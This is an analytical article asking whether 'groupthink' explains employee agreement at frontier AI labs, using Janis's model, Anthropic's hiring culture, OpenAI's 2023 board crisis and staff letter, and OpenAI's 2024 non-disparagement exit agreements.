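# Groupthink concerns about frontier AI labs: OpenAI's 2023 board crisis and employee dissent

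## What groupthink means, and who says it of AI labs

In social psychology, groupthink is the way a close-knit group can want agreement so much that its members stop testing their decisions. The journalist William Whyte coined the word in 1952. The psychologist Irving Janis gave it its present meaning in 1971, when he used it to explain several American foreign policy disasters. Critics now apply it to frontier AI labs, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable AI models. They argue that these companies discourage staff from disagreeing, even though the staff are often the only people able to notice a danger early.

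The argument keeps returning to four episodes:

- November 2023: OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within days nearly all the company's employees signed a letter saying they might leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned, which he did.
- May 2024: Journalists disclosed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements under which they could lose equity they had already earned unless they promised not to criticise the company.
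- June 2024: Current and former employees of AI labs published the "Right to Warn" letter, which asked the companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.
- Autumn 2026: Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September over safety. On 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, Coxon joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*.

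Some of these people said the same thing together, some kept quiet because of their contracts, and some objected in public. Commentators have called all of this "groupthink", but Janis used the term more narrowly.

### Janis's model

Janis studied small circles of advisers, such as the one that approved the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs landing in Cuba. He argued in *Group think* that groups often lose the advantages of deciding together when their members work closely, share the same values and face a crisis that puts everyone under intense stress. He wrote that the danger grows with the "amiability and esprit de corps" of a policy-making in-group.

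The full model runs from conditions to symptoms to bad decisions. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, describes three kinds of condition. The first is cohesion, which Janis thought necessary but not sufficient. The second is faults in how the group works: isolation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial, a lack of methodical procedures, and members with similar backgrounds and ideologies. The third is stress, especially the threat of a loss combined with little hope of finding anything better than the leader's plan. *Collaborative Irrationality, Akrasia, and Groupthink* adds a detail that matters for large companies: the insulated group may shut out qualified experts within its own organisation, treating them as outsiders until it has made the decision.

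Janis derived eight symptoms from these conditions. Members censor their own doubts and put pressure on anyone who voices one. They assume that silence means everyone agrees. They believe in the group's inherent morality, feel invulnerable, explain warnings away and stereotype their opponents. Some appoint themselves "mindguards" and keep unwelcome information from the rest. The group then considers few alternatives, makes little use of experts and prepares no fallback. In 1989 Janis wrote that groupthink should be diagnosed only when practically all the symptoms are present, along with the conditions that precede them and the defects in decision-making that follow.

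Later research has given the model little support. Aldag cites a 2000 experiment in which Won-Woo Park tested 23 of its predictions, confirming two and finding significant results in the opposite direction for seven. *groupthink theory*, a literature review, reports that only a few of the model's 24 variables have been adequately tested. Support is particularly weak for cohesion, the condition Janis thought essential. In one study Aldag describes, more cohesive groups showed less self-censorship and more dissent.

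An older, more modest finding does hold up: people rely too heavily on agreement. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people went along with a unanimous majority against plain evidence. Aldag accepts "groupthink" as shorthand for this tendency, provided nobody takes it as proof of Janis's whole model. Critics of AI labs almost always use the word in this shorthand sense.

### Four other explanations for agreement

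From outside, a group affected by groupthink looks like any other group that agrees, with one public position and no objections. At least four other things can produce the same appearance, and each would leave different evidence.

| Explanation | What happens | Evidence that would tell it apart from groupthink |
|---|---|---|
| Preference falsification | People state in public a view they do not hold in private, because of social or material pressure | Anonymous answers, private messages or later accounts reveal doubts that people knew they had at the time |
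| Shared financial interest | Each person gains from the same outcome and would choose it alone | Support rises with the size of a person's stake, and changes when the expected payout changes |
| Silence bought or compelled | A contract or the fear of punishment stops people from speaking | A clause, a legal threat or a sanction exists, and people speak once the company releases them |
| Selection | Hiring and departures leave mostly people who agree | Employees held the view before they joined, and anonymous polls find little doubt among those who stay |

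A claim of groupthink needs positive evidence from a record of how the group made its decision. The record would have to show members failing to discuss options, talking themselves out of warnings, or dropping doubts for the sake of harmony when no contract or payout required it. Private companies rarely publish such records.

Preference falsification is the hardest of the four to separate from groupthink, because Janis lists self-censorship as a symptom of groupthink. A person who falsifies a preference knows what they really think, whereas in groupthink the wish to agree distorts the judgement itself, so an anonymous poll taken at the time might find no dissent. In an intermediate case, which Richard Schanck described in the 1930s as pluralistic ignorance, each doubter stays quiet because they believe everyone else is convinced.

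Signed public statements are weak evidence of what lab employees think. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained his move to the company and gave his views on safety-minded people working at AI firms. He showed the post to Anthropic's communications staff before publishing it, and stressed that he spoke only for himself. Nothing suggests that this review changed what he wrote. But if employees commonly clear their writing first, outsiders see only the opinions they are willing to show their employer.

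Employees may also defend a company because they own a valuable stake in it. Anthropic's stock market flotation created hundreds of millionaires, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*. When an employee with such a stake also thinks the company is good for the world, outsiders can't tell how much each reason matters. It would help to find cases where employees' views don't follow their financial interests, as when somebody gives up equity in order to object, or when staff with no equity support the company just as firmly.

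Selection also overlaps with Janis's model, since he counted similar backgrounds among the conditions for groupthink. Evidence of selection does not rule out groupthink, but it makes groupthink less necessary as an explanation, because if members had no doubts to begin with, there were none for group pressure to suppress.

### Who uses the word, and for what

The most direct charge comes from Douglas Yeung of RAND, an American policy research institute. Yeung (2024), in *AI companies say safety is a priority. It’s not*, a commentary for the San Francisco Chronicle, objected to OpenAI's wish for employees who are "perfectly aligned" with its mission. In practice, Yeung wrote, this means "a lot of groupthink". (Others have said the same of the OpenAI board that dismissed Altman.)

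Yeung's argument fits the term "groupthink" better than the examples do. Engineers warned about the Challenger space shuttle's boosters before the 1986 disaster, and their managers overruled them. A Microsoft engineer complained that the company's AI tools produced violent and sexual images. When Microsoft would not withdraw the tools, he posted his concerns publicly, and by his account the company's lawyers then told him to delete the post. Frances Haugen, who released internal Facebook research in 2021, described one colleague after another wearing themselves out working on the problem from inside the company. These people all voiced their doubts, but managers would not listen or lawyers wanted them quiet, which is a different failure from a group never hearing doubts.

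The remedies in the commentary address both failures. Yeung wants companies to ban non-disparagement clauses (promises not to criticise the company), but thinks this is not enough where an insular culture still discourages concerns that might slow progress. Yeung therefore also recommends that companies reward people who find flaws and appoint a devil's advocate in each software or policy team to oppose the consensus. Janis recommended a devil's advocate as well. The role should help most where doubts go unspoken, and it would have done little for the Challenger engineers. Yeung also points to military special operations forces, which prize cohesion yet encourage dissent from anyone regardless of rank. That example is consistent with the research on cohesion, since it suggests that close-knit groups can still argue.

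The word also appears on the online forums where AI safety researchers debate whether to work for the labs. One participant who was considering Anthropic described three ways employees come to share a company's outlook: people who already lean that way choose to join, conversation with colleagues changes their minds, and the wish to keep earning biases their judgement. The participant expected the first two to have the most influence and thought persuasion by colleagues was broadly healthy. Critics replied that people often wrongly believe they are immune to groupthink. They added that if colleagues hold their views partly because of selection and money, a newcomer who is not swayed by money can still absorb those views from them.

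Another forum argument reaches a similar conclusion without using the word "groupthink" or assuming that anybody's judgement has failed. It starts from a simplified choice between releasing a dangerous AI system and going bankrupt. For a company that values only money, the end of the world is no worse than bankruptcy, so any chance of survival favours release. The company could act irresponsibly even if every employee were responsible and preferred to hold back. It could hire people who are reluctant to speak up, confine knowledge of the risk to one team, or replace objectors one at a time. Unless many people objected together, those who did would lose their jobs and only briefly delay the release. These mechanisms are possibilities, not findings about any particular lab, and by the test above they amount to selection and compelled silence.

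An OpenAI employee who joined that discussion saw no need to assume that disagreement was taboo at the company. The employee wrote that most people treat a job as a job, and that a company that roughly doubles every year cannot keep everyone in agreement. But the same employee called selective hiring "very real", saying that many people who fear AI could cause human extinction refuse to join and others leave because they feel sidelined. If that is right, OpenAI's staff agree less than outsiders think, and much of the agreement they do have exists because people with those fears stay away or leave.

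### Anthropic's shared beliefs

In 2026 much of this discussion turned to Anthropic, the lab with the most explicit shared creed. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. Nolan reports that most of them did so because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly. Most early staff came from the AI safety community, and many from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good, so their shared views may predate the company. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews published by the research organisation FAR.AI, AI safety experts named insularity and a lack of independent thought among their field's mistakes, though they did not agree on which mistakes mattered most.

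Other writers describe something close to groupthink in religious terms. In *Inside the cult of Anthropic*, d'Ancona (2026) used the word "cult" and accused Anthropic of "pious claims" about preventing a catastrophe that its own pace brings nearer. In *他预言AI将毁灭人类，却仍在全力建造它* (August 2026), Zhao, a Chinese financial journalist, quoted a major investor who privately considers Dario Amodei, the chief executive, more a religious leader than a businessman. Every two weeks Amodei speaks to the whole staff from a long document about AI, politics and war, in sessions employees call "Dario's Vision Quests". A person who dealt with the founders in the early days told Zhao that fear of Altman had held the founders together and served as a rallying cry.

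Several of Janis's conditions and symptoms are recognisable here, though well short of "practically all" of them: cohesion, a dominant leader, confidence in the group's morality and a dark view of a rival. Janis advised leaders to withhold their own opinion when setting a group a task, and Amodei evidently does the opposite. In *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time on company culture and credits frequent, plain-spoken communication with keeping employees aligned. A leader's frankness can encourage disagreement as easily as discourage it. It would be useful to know how often employees contradict Amodei in these sessions, and what happens to them afterwards.

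Hiring is the better-documented practice. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, a report for Axios, described the "culture interview" that every Anthropic candidate has with an employee nominated for the task. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Another wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for employees, that they had admitted they would be unhappy and the interviewer "didn't seem to like that answer". Interviewers also ask about a moral quandary the candidate has faced. A former employee said the questions are suggested and not fully scripted, and two former employees told Mills that the stock question was not always part of the process. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, said the interview itself has existed "since day one".

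This selection is deliberate, and its stated purpose is to keep out people who come for the money. It is less clear how well it works, since anyone who wants the job can guess the right answer, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for interview coaching. The screen may admit both believers and people who have learned to sound like them, in which case some preference falsification is present from the first day. It also doesn't settle what happens to an employee who later disagrees.

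In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes being recruited in 2022. The recruiter asked whether he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity, and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so. Vendrov says he decided to join during a conversation in which a co-founder spoke of having the trust of "serious people" in Washington. Both scenes show persuasion by status and example, which is common in recruitment and not sinister in itself. Vendrov warns that these are one junior employee's memories of a few months, and he chose them partly because sharing them does not violate the spirit of the confidentiality agreements he signed.

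### Shared mission and shared evidence

Anthropic's defenders can answer that a shared mission doesn't mean employees are suppressing doubts, since people who join a company for its purpose will naturally agree about that purpose and may still argue about everything else. Janis would have accepted this much, since he thought that a group with defined roles and a tradition of critical inquiry could decide better than any of its members alone. An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remains true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center" and wants AI companies to compete on safety. That statement describes the mission but doesn't address whether employees can question how the company pursues it.

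Another answer is that insiders agree because they have seen the same evidence. They use the most capable models before anyone else and read results that the company does not publish, so their shared conclusion may be the reasonable one. This is a fair reply to the accusation that employees are pressured to agree, but it does less to show that they are right. *Making better decisions in groups* identifies two ways that group members lose their independence: they start out too similar, with the same experience or evidence, or they adapt to one another by talking. Either way their errors become correlated, and adding more people eventually stops helping much. If *n* people make equally reliable estimates whose errors have variance σ² and pairwise correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*), which never falls below ρσ². With a correlation of only 0.1, the average of a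 thousand colleagues' estimates is about as accurate as the average of ten independent ones. Near-unanimity among employees can therefore be much weaker confirmation than their numbers suggest, even if they are sincere, free to speak and well informed.

If lab employees agree because they share evidence, people with similar access should reach similar conclusions wherever they work. Participants in the forum debates doubt that they do. Staff at several competing labs appear to believe that their own company would use its power better than the rival that would replace it, and they cannot all be right. Beliefs that vary by employer are probably due partly to selection, loyalty or pay. Coxon had inside access at Anthropic and came to reject its course, but one resignation does not show how many remaining employees have similar doubts.

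Nolan's reporting for Fortune suggests that Anthropic's employees do not all share a single creed. The company has grown to more than 5,000 employees, and the headline divides them into true believers, effective altruists and people hoping to profit from the flotation. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Former allies have also broken with it. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". Company-wide groupthink is unlikely in a workforce with factions, and rapid hiring makes it less likely each year. Janis's theory, however, concerns the few people who make the decisions. Thousands of staff can disagree while leaders seldom hear it, so whether staff disagree and whether leaders hear them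 require separate evidence.

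## How nearly all of OpenAI's staff came to sign one letter in November 2023

By 21 November 2023, four days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, 745 of the company's roughly 770 employees (about 97%) had reportedly signed the letter calling for his return. One outside commentator compared this to a communist election, while others saw employees defending their company against a board that had nearly wrecked it.

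### The board and the employees' equity

OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the for-profit company in which employees, Microsoft and other investors held stakes. But the directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making advanced AI benefit humanity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who joined the board in 2018, testified that she had believed this structure could "resist pressure from investors", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

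McCauley was testifying in Musk v. Altman, the lawsuit that produced much of what outsiders now know about the crisis. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competing AI company, had sued OpenAI, claiming that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so its verdict does not settle which witnesses were right about Altman.

OpenAI's employees held equity as profit participation units, which entitled them to a share of future profits. They could not sell these units on a stock market, but by November 2023 the investment firm Thrive Capital, and possibly others, had offered to buy them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Fortune (2023) reported that this tender offer was due to close at the start of December and that nobody had yet wired the money, and judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman.

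The board had six members that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, president Greg Brockman, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were McCauley, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. A majority of four could remove any director without warning or a formal meeting.

Sutskever supplied the fourth vote. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had waited until most directors were not "obviously friendly" with Altman. When the three outside directors asked for evidence, he sent them a 52-page memo that accused Altman of lying and of setting executives against one another. According to Fortune (2026), Toner testified that the directors had acted on "a pattern of behavior" rather than a single event. Altman disputes this. He testified about "misunderstandings"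 and said "I was not trying to deceive the board", according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

### From the firing to the return

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had fired Altman because he was not "consistently candid in his communications" with it, but gave no examples. It also removed Brockman as chairman and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. Brockman quit within hours, as did three senior researchers. Sutskever defended the decision at a staff meeting and denied that it was a hostile takeover.

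Investors spent Saturday pressing for Altman's return, and the directors discussed it with him. That night most employees, including Murati, publicly declared support for Altman and Brockman, many by posting heart emojis. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, called it "the night of a hundred hearts". The directors also talked briefly with Anthropic that weekend about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership.

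On Sunday Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, while Murati and other executives pushed for a new board. The directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Shear promised to investigate how the board had handled the firing, a process he said had "seriously damaged our trust", PYMNTS reported.

By the time the staff letter became public on Monday 20 November, its signers had the option of moving to Microsoft. According to the time-stamped briefings listed in The Information's *OpenAI's PR Challenge*, the site reported at 12:17 a.m. Pacific time that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said Altman, Brockman and other OpenAI employees would join the company. It reported the letter at 6:49 a.m.

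They demanded that every director resign, that new directors take over and that Altman and Brockman return. They told the board that its handling of the firing had "jeopardized all this work", as quoted in InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. According to Gulf News, they added that Microsoft had promised positions for everyone "should we choose to join", so they were threatening to resign but had not committed to it.

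The reported number of signatories rose quickly. Gulf News reported up to 500 of 770 employees. *Sam Altman hired by Microsoft, OpenAI employees threaten to quit* (Zahn, 2023) reported nearly 600 after ABC News obtained a copy of the letter. *Hundreds of OpenAI employees threaten to follow Altman to Microsoft* (AllSides, 2023) cited NBC News for 667, and by Tuesday the reported figure was 745. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who now said he deeply regretted his part in the firing.

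The board held out at first. On Monday night, an executive told staff in a memo that talks would resume the next morning "when everyone's had a little more sleep", according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). By Wednesday 22 November the two sides had a deal. Altman returned as chief executive without a board seat and agreed to an investigation of his conduct. D'Angelo stayed on the board, and Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left.

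### Reasons to want Altman back

Employees could object to how the board had treated Altman without admiring him. The directors had given him a few minutes' notice and would not explain their decision even to their own staff. According to PYMNTS, the signers wrote that senior leaders had tried to accommodate the board's concerns, and that the directors had offered no evidence for their allegations. In an online forum discussion that week, a participant who worked in finance recalled that their firm had explained even a small round of layoffs to the remaining staff the same day. An OpenAI employee who expected the same, this person wrote, might well wonder "If this is how they treat the CEO, how will they treat me?" Another participant objected that an ordinary employee is in a very different position from a chief executive. Still, employees had reasonable grounds to distrust a board that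 behaved this way, and they could have come to distrust it independently.

Loyalty probably mattered too, since staff publicly posted messages supporting Altman on Saturday night, before Microsoft had offered anybody a job. But employees may have posted some of these messages for their colleagues to see. Employees had also heard more from Altman's side than from the board's. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff and telling them "There's been an evil coup." This is second-hand evidence from somebody defending her own decision. If it is accurate, the directors could have responded with their own account but chose not to.

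Employees also had a financial reason to sign, whatever they thought of Altman. According to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023), unnamed current and former employees told Business Insider a couple of weeks after the crisis that they disliked the idea of working at Microsoft, partly because they thought it slow and bureaucratic and partly because they stood to lose the chance to sell equity at the $86 billion valuation. Meanwhile, some investors considered writing down their OpenAI holdings to zero, apparently to force the board out, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*.

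A forum participant pointed out that signing could also have spread like a bank run. Each new signature made a mass departure more believable, which lowered the likely value of equity in the company left behind and gave the next person more reason to sign. On this account, people with no strong feelings about Altman would still have signed, without anyone having to talk them out of their doubts.

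The financial explanation fits the events well, but nobody has published the evidence needed to test it. If money was decisive, employees with large holdings should have signed sooner, and been more likely to sign, than recent hires with little equity. The tender offer went ahead after Altman returned, so the signers did protect their payout, but we can't tell from this how many signed for that reason.

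Some signers feared for the company's survival. Sutskever said in his deposition that executives had warned the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. By his account, Toner replied that allowing this could be consistent with the mission. Employees took her remark as proof of fanaticism. Toner's defenders answered that the nonprofit's charter puts humanity's interests above the company's survival, and that most of the staff evidently disagreed with it.

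Sutskever testified that he changed sides because he did not think OpenAI would survive otherwise, CTech reported. He also said in the deposition that he had not been concerned about losing his equity. He has an interest in how people see his motives, since his stake was worth about $7 billion by the time of the trial, and his lawyer would not let him say what he had thought it was worth in 2023. But he had wanted Altman gone for a year, and a wish to save the company would explain his reversal even if he had not changed his mind about Altman.

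The danger of collapse came partly from the employees, because the company would fall apart only if they actually left. A former employee told Business Insider that the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff, according to Wccftech. If most signers privately had no intention of leaving, the letter was successful collective bargaining. Each signer risked little, since the letter committed nobody to resign.

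### Reasons to sign anyway

Other employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressure to sign. Wccftech's account gives no number for them, and because they are anonymous, outsiders cannot check who they were or how much pressure they faced. Toner said on a TED podcast in May 2024 that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman (Fortune, 2024). She had lost her board seat in the crisis and had an obvious interest in showing that the staff were less united than they looked. But she had also been in contact with senior people inside the company, so her claim deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

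Such pressure is plausible because the letter publicly listed who had signed. With 745 signatures, the remaining employees, about 25 people, were easy to identify. Once Altman's return seemed likely, they could expect to work for a chief executive who knew they had not signed. Forum participants added that managers tended to own the most equity, so a boss with a lot at stake might have asked an employee to sign that same day. Most of these commentators had no inside knowledge and were describing incentives, not incidents that anyone had witnessed.

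Sworn testimony now lets readers compare what two of the signers privately thought of Altman with the letter they signed. Sutskever confirmed in his deposition that he had thought "Termination" appropriate when he wrote his memo. Murati had given him most of the screenshots in it. In testimony played at the trial, she said that Altman had been "creating chaos" and was at times deceptive with her and others, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) gives an example from Murati's testimony, in which she said that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe this was true.

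In her deposition, Toner sharply criticised Murati's conduct that weekend. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* quotes her as saying that Murati "was waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and had not realised "that she was the wind". According to AIChief, a less established site, Toner added that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her own conversations with the board had contributed to the firing. If so, hundreds of employees signed the letter alongside Murati, then interim chief executive, without knowing that she shared some of the directors' concerns.

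This resembles preference falsification but is not a clear case, because Murati and Sutskever could each think Altman deceptive and still prefer his return to the loss of the company. Both now run AI companies that compete with OpenAI, and Murati had earlier denied complaining to the board about Altman, as Fortune (2024) noted. Their testimony still shows that someone could sign the letter despite serious doubts about him. But both were unusually senior, and an engineer who had never dealt with Altman directly may have had no such doubts to hide.

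Some evidence suggests that less senior staff were uneasy. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI during the crisis, testified for Musk's side that she worried about the new directors because they lacked their predecessors' safety experience. Hiring and pay probably limited the number of employees who thought like her. Altman had said in an interview that he personally approved every hire, and several forum participants suspected that OpenAI's generous pay attracted many people who cared little about its charter.

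### Why the count reveals so little

A threshold model, in which each person joins an action once enough others have, shows how far a public count can differ from private opinion. The following numbers are invented.

Suppose a company has 770 employees, of whom 300 will sign a letter whatever anyone else does and 40 will never sign. The other 430 will each sign only after seeing a certain number of signatures, and their thresholds run one by one from 300 to 729. Once the first 300 people have signed, the person whose threshold is 300 signs too. That makes 301 signatures, so the person whose threshold is 301 signs next, and so on up to the person whose threshold is 729. The letter ends with 730 signatures, or 95% of the staff, although 430 of the signers would not have signed first.

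If the lowest of those 430 thresholds were 301 instead of 300, the same 300 people would sign, but the letter would stop there, at 39%, because nobody else would have a threshold of 300 or lower. The two companies differ only in that one employee is slightly more hesitant, yet a newspaper would describe one workforce as united and the other as split.

The example does not show that OpenAI's staff behaved this way, and a threshold can come from something other than fear. Some people wait because a threat to resign works only if many others make it, and some treat colleagues' signatures as evidence that the letter is right. The speed of the count doesn't separate these cases, because news of the letter broke before seven on a Monday morning in California and some of the later signers may have been asleep. Learning what employees privately wanted would have required an anonymous survey that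 week, or at least a record of who signed when and what they had seen by then. No such survey or record is public.

### Did the board show groupthink?

Some commentators also accused the directors of groupthink. Four of them had secretly decided to remove the head of one of the world's most prominent companies, and within five days they had agreed to his return.

The board's decision to fire Sam Altman had several of the faults that Janis associated with groupthink, including isolation from outsiders, little use of people with relevant knowledge and no fallback plan. The directors did not consult investors, and Microsoft's executives learned of the firing about a minute before the public did. In his memo, Sutskever suggested people the board could talk to. Asked in his deposition why he had not spoken to several people named in it, he answered "It didn't occur to me", and he did not recall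 discussing the idea with other directors. He had relied heavily on Murati, and said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". He had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the firing. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

The directors had a reason for the secrecy, though. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman "would just find a way to make them disappear", meaning the board's discussions. One forum participant argued that any warning to Microsoft or Brockman would have reached Altman within minutes, and that he could then have tried to break up the majority by expelling Toner, who had recently published an article praising Anthropic and criticising OpenAI. This was an inference from press reports, but Sutskever's testimony makes it more credible, since he admitted that he had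 at one point supported removing her. If the directors thought they had only days, they could not have consulted widely without giving up the decision.

The directors also had little of the cohesion that Janis's model requires. Sutskever said he had seldom dealt with Toner or McCauley in 2023. He was "very unhappy" about the proposed merger with Anthropic, which the other directors viewed more favourably. The coalition broke up within three days, when he publicly deserted it by Monday. The directors were trying to remove a dominant leader rather than deferring to one. They had asked for evidence before acting, and Murati later supported part of it under oath. No public testimony describes a director who doubted the plan and kept quiet for the sake of harmony.

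The evidence therefore points more to poor preparation than to groupthink. Fortune (2023) reported that Toner defended the aim as making OpenAI stronger and complained to the Wall Street Journal of an "intimidation tactic" by the company during the crisis. Neither point explains why the directors had no public account of their reasons ready for the employees their plan depended on.

Taylor and Summers, the new directors, hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the firing. In March 2024, OpenAI announced that the firm had found that Altman's behaviour "did not mandate removal". According to the company's summary, the old board had acted within its discretion but hastily and without a full inquiry, which matches Sutskever's description of a rushed process. But the summary came from the company, which Altman was running again, and OpenAI released no written report, though many employees had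 expected one. Altman has said that new directors received oral briefings on the findings, but a person involved disputes his account. Employees who had signed the letter without knowing the board's reasons therefore had no full report to check those reasons against.

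## Exit agreements that made former staff choose between equity and criticism

Former employees could have told OpenAI's staff and the public some of what the old board would not, but many had promised never to criticise the company. *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Kelsey Piper, 2024), published by Vox on 17 May, revealed the exit agreement that contained this promise. Five days later, Vox published the company documents behind the agreement.

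### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

The agreement contained a lifelong non-disparagement clause. Unlike a confidentiality clause, which protects a company's secrets, a non-disparagement clause also covers opinions and publicly known facts. Piper found that even admitting the agreement existed would violate it, so a former employee who was asked why they never commented on OpenAI could not cite the agreement as the reason.

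A departing employee who refused to sign the agreement, or who signed it and later broke either promise, could lose all their vested equity. Vox reported that OpenAI's staff often received most of their expected pay as equity and thought of the vested part as theirs, like salary already paid. Other companies also pay departing staff to keep quiet, but usually with extra money, whereas OpenAI offered only what the person had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, an employment lawyer in California, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

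A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims (a promise not to sue) if they wanted to keep their vested units. But in two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to read them, a company representative insisted on the deadline. A representative warned another employee, who wanted two more weeks, that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity". A week is little time to find a lawyer and make a decision worth millions of dollars, and Vox reported that most departing employees gave in.

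One former employee refused the first version of the agreement and took legal advice. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and instead told him he could not take part in future tender offers unless he signed. That might have left him with valuable equity he could not sell.

OpenAI based these threats on the incorporation documents of the company that holds employees' equity. Those documents gave OpenAI "sole and absolute discretion" to cut to zero the vested equity of anyone it dismissed, and let it choose who could sell in a tender offer. Signing the exit agreement does not appear to have removed these powers, so even people who had signed had a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI.

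### Kokotajlo, Leike and the quiet departures

Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign the exit agreement. He wrote that he had quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that is generally smarter than people). He publicly confirmed that by not signing he gave up what would probably have become a huge sum. Piper gave no figure for him but estimated that a departing employee's vested equity was likely worth millions.

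After Piper's article, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. If that is accurate, Kokotajlo should have kept his equity. But he had no such assurance when he declined to sign, so his refusal is good evidence that he meant what he said about the company, though much weaker evidence that he was right.

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned the same week Piper's article appeared. They had jointly led OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial". Leike at first wrote only "I resigned". A few days later he explained that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan later quoted that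 line in a letter to Altman (U.S. Senate, 2024).

Leike's statement shows that the threat did not silence everybody. It isn't publicly known whether he had signed anything by then, and he may not have needed to, because he had 60 days to decide. Piper thought the agreement was a "very clear reason" why other former employees said so little. It was probably a large part of the reason, but people also leave jobs quietly out of courtesy, to secure a reference, or because they have no complaint. The public did not yet know that Sutskever had accused Altman of lying in a memo, and readers of Sutskever's farewell could not tell whether it reflected his real opinion, good manners or a contract.

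### What OpenAI's leaders knew

Altman apologised on 18 May. He said OpenAI had never clawed back anyone's vested equity and the provision should never have been in its documents. He wrote of the threat, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that "the team did catch this ~month ago".

Four days later, Vox published documents that these executives had signed. Kwon and Diane Yoon, the vice-president in charge of personnel, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the non-disclosure agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. Vox asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. Kwon apologised for the distress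 caused to former staff but did not directly answer the question.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman did know. His signature proves only that he could have known, because chief executives do not always closely read the long documents that lawyers draft for them to sign. This excuse is weaker for Kwon, whose letter stated the condition in one plain sentence. In April 2025, after twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Musk's lawsuit, Fortune (2025) quoted a declaration in which Todor Markov, a former researcher, wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices and how involved he was in them. Markov now works for Anthropic, a competitor.

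Even if Altman's claim about clawbacks was entirely true, the threat of losing equity could still have deterred former staff from criticizing OpenAI. The company could also have barred someone from tender offers without that counting as a clawback. By Kwon's own account, OpenAI had known about the provision for about a month, but it publicly promised to change the paperwork only after Piper exposed it.

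### What OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI told Vox on 22 May that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers. It also released former employees from existing clauses "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the leaver. That summer a spokesperson described the change more broadly, saying that OpenAI had voided the clauses for "all current and former employees" in May, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff* (2024). The two statements differ on mutual agreements, and the difference could matter a good deal because senior people are probably the most likely to have negotiated such agreements.

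Outsiders had trouble checking which former employees OpenAI had released from their non-disparagement agreements. A forum post, *OpenAI Fallout*, pointed out that anyone still bound could not say so, which meant OpenAI could have released only some people and still received good press. Its author suspected that prominent safety researchers had not received the release email, but had no direct evidence.

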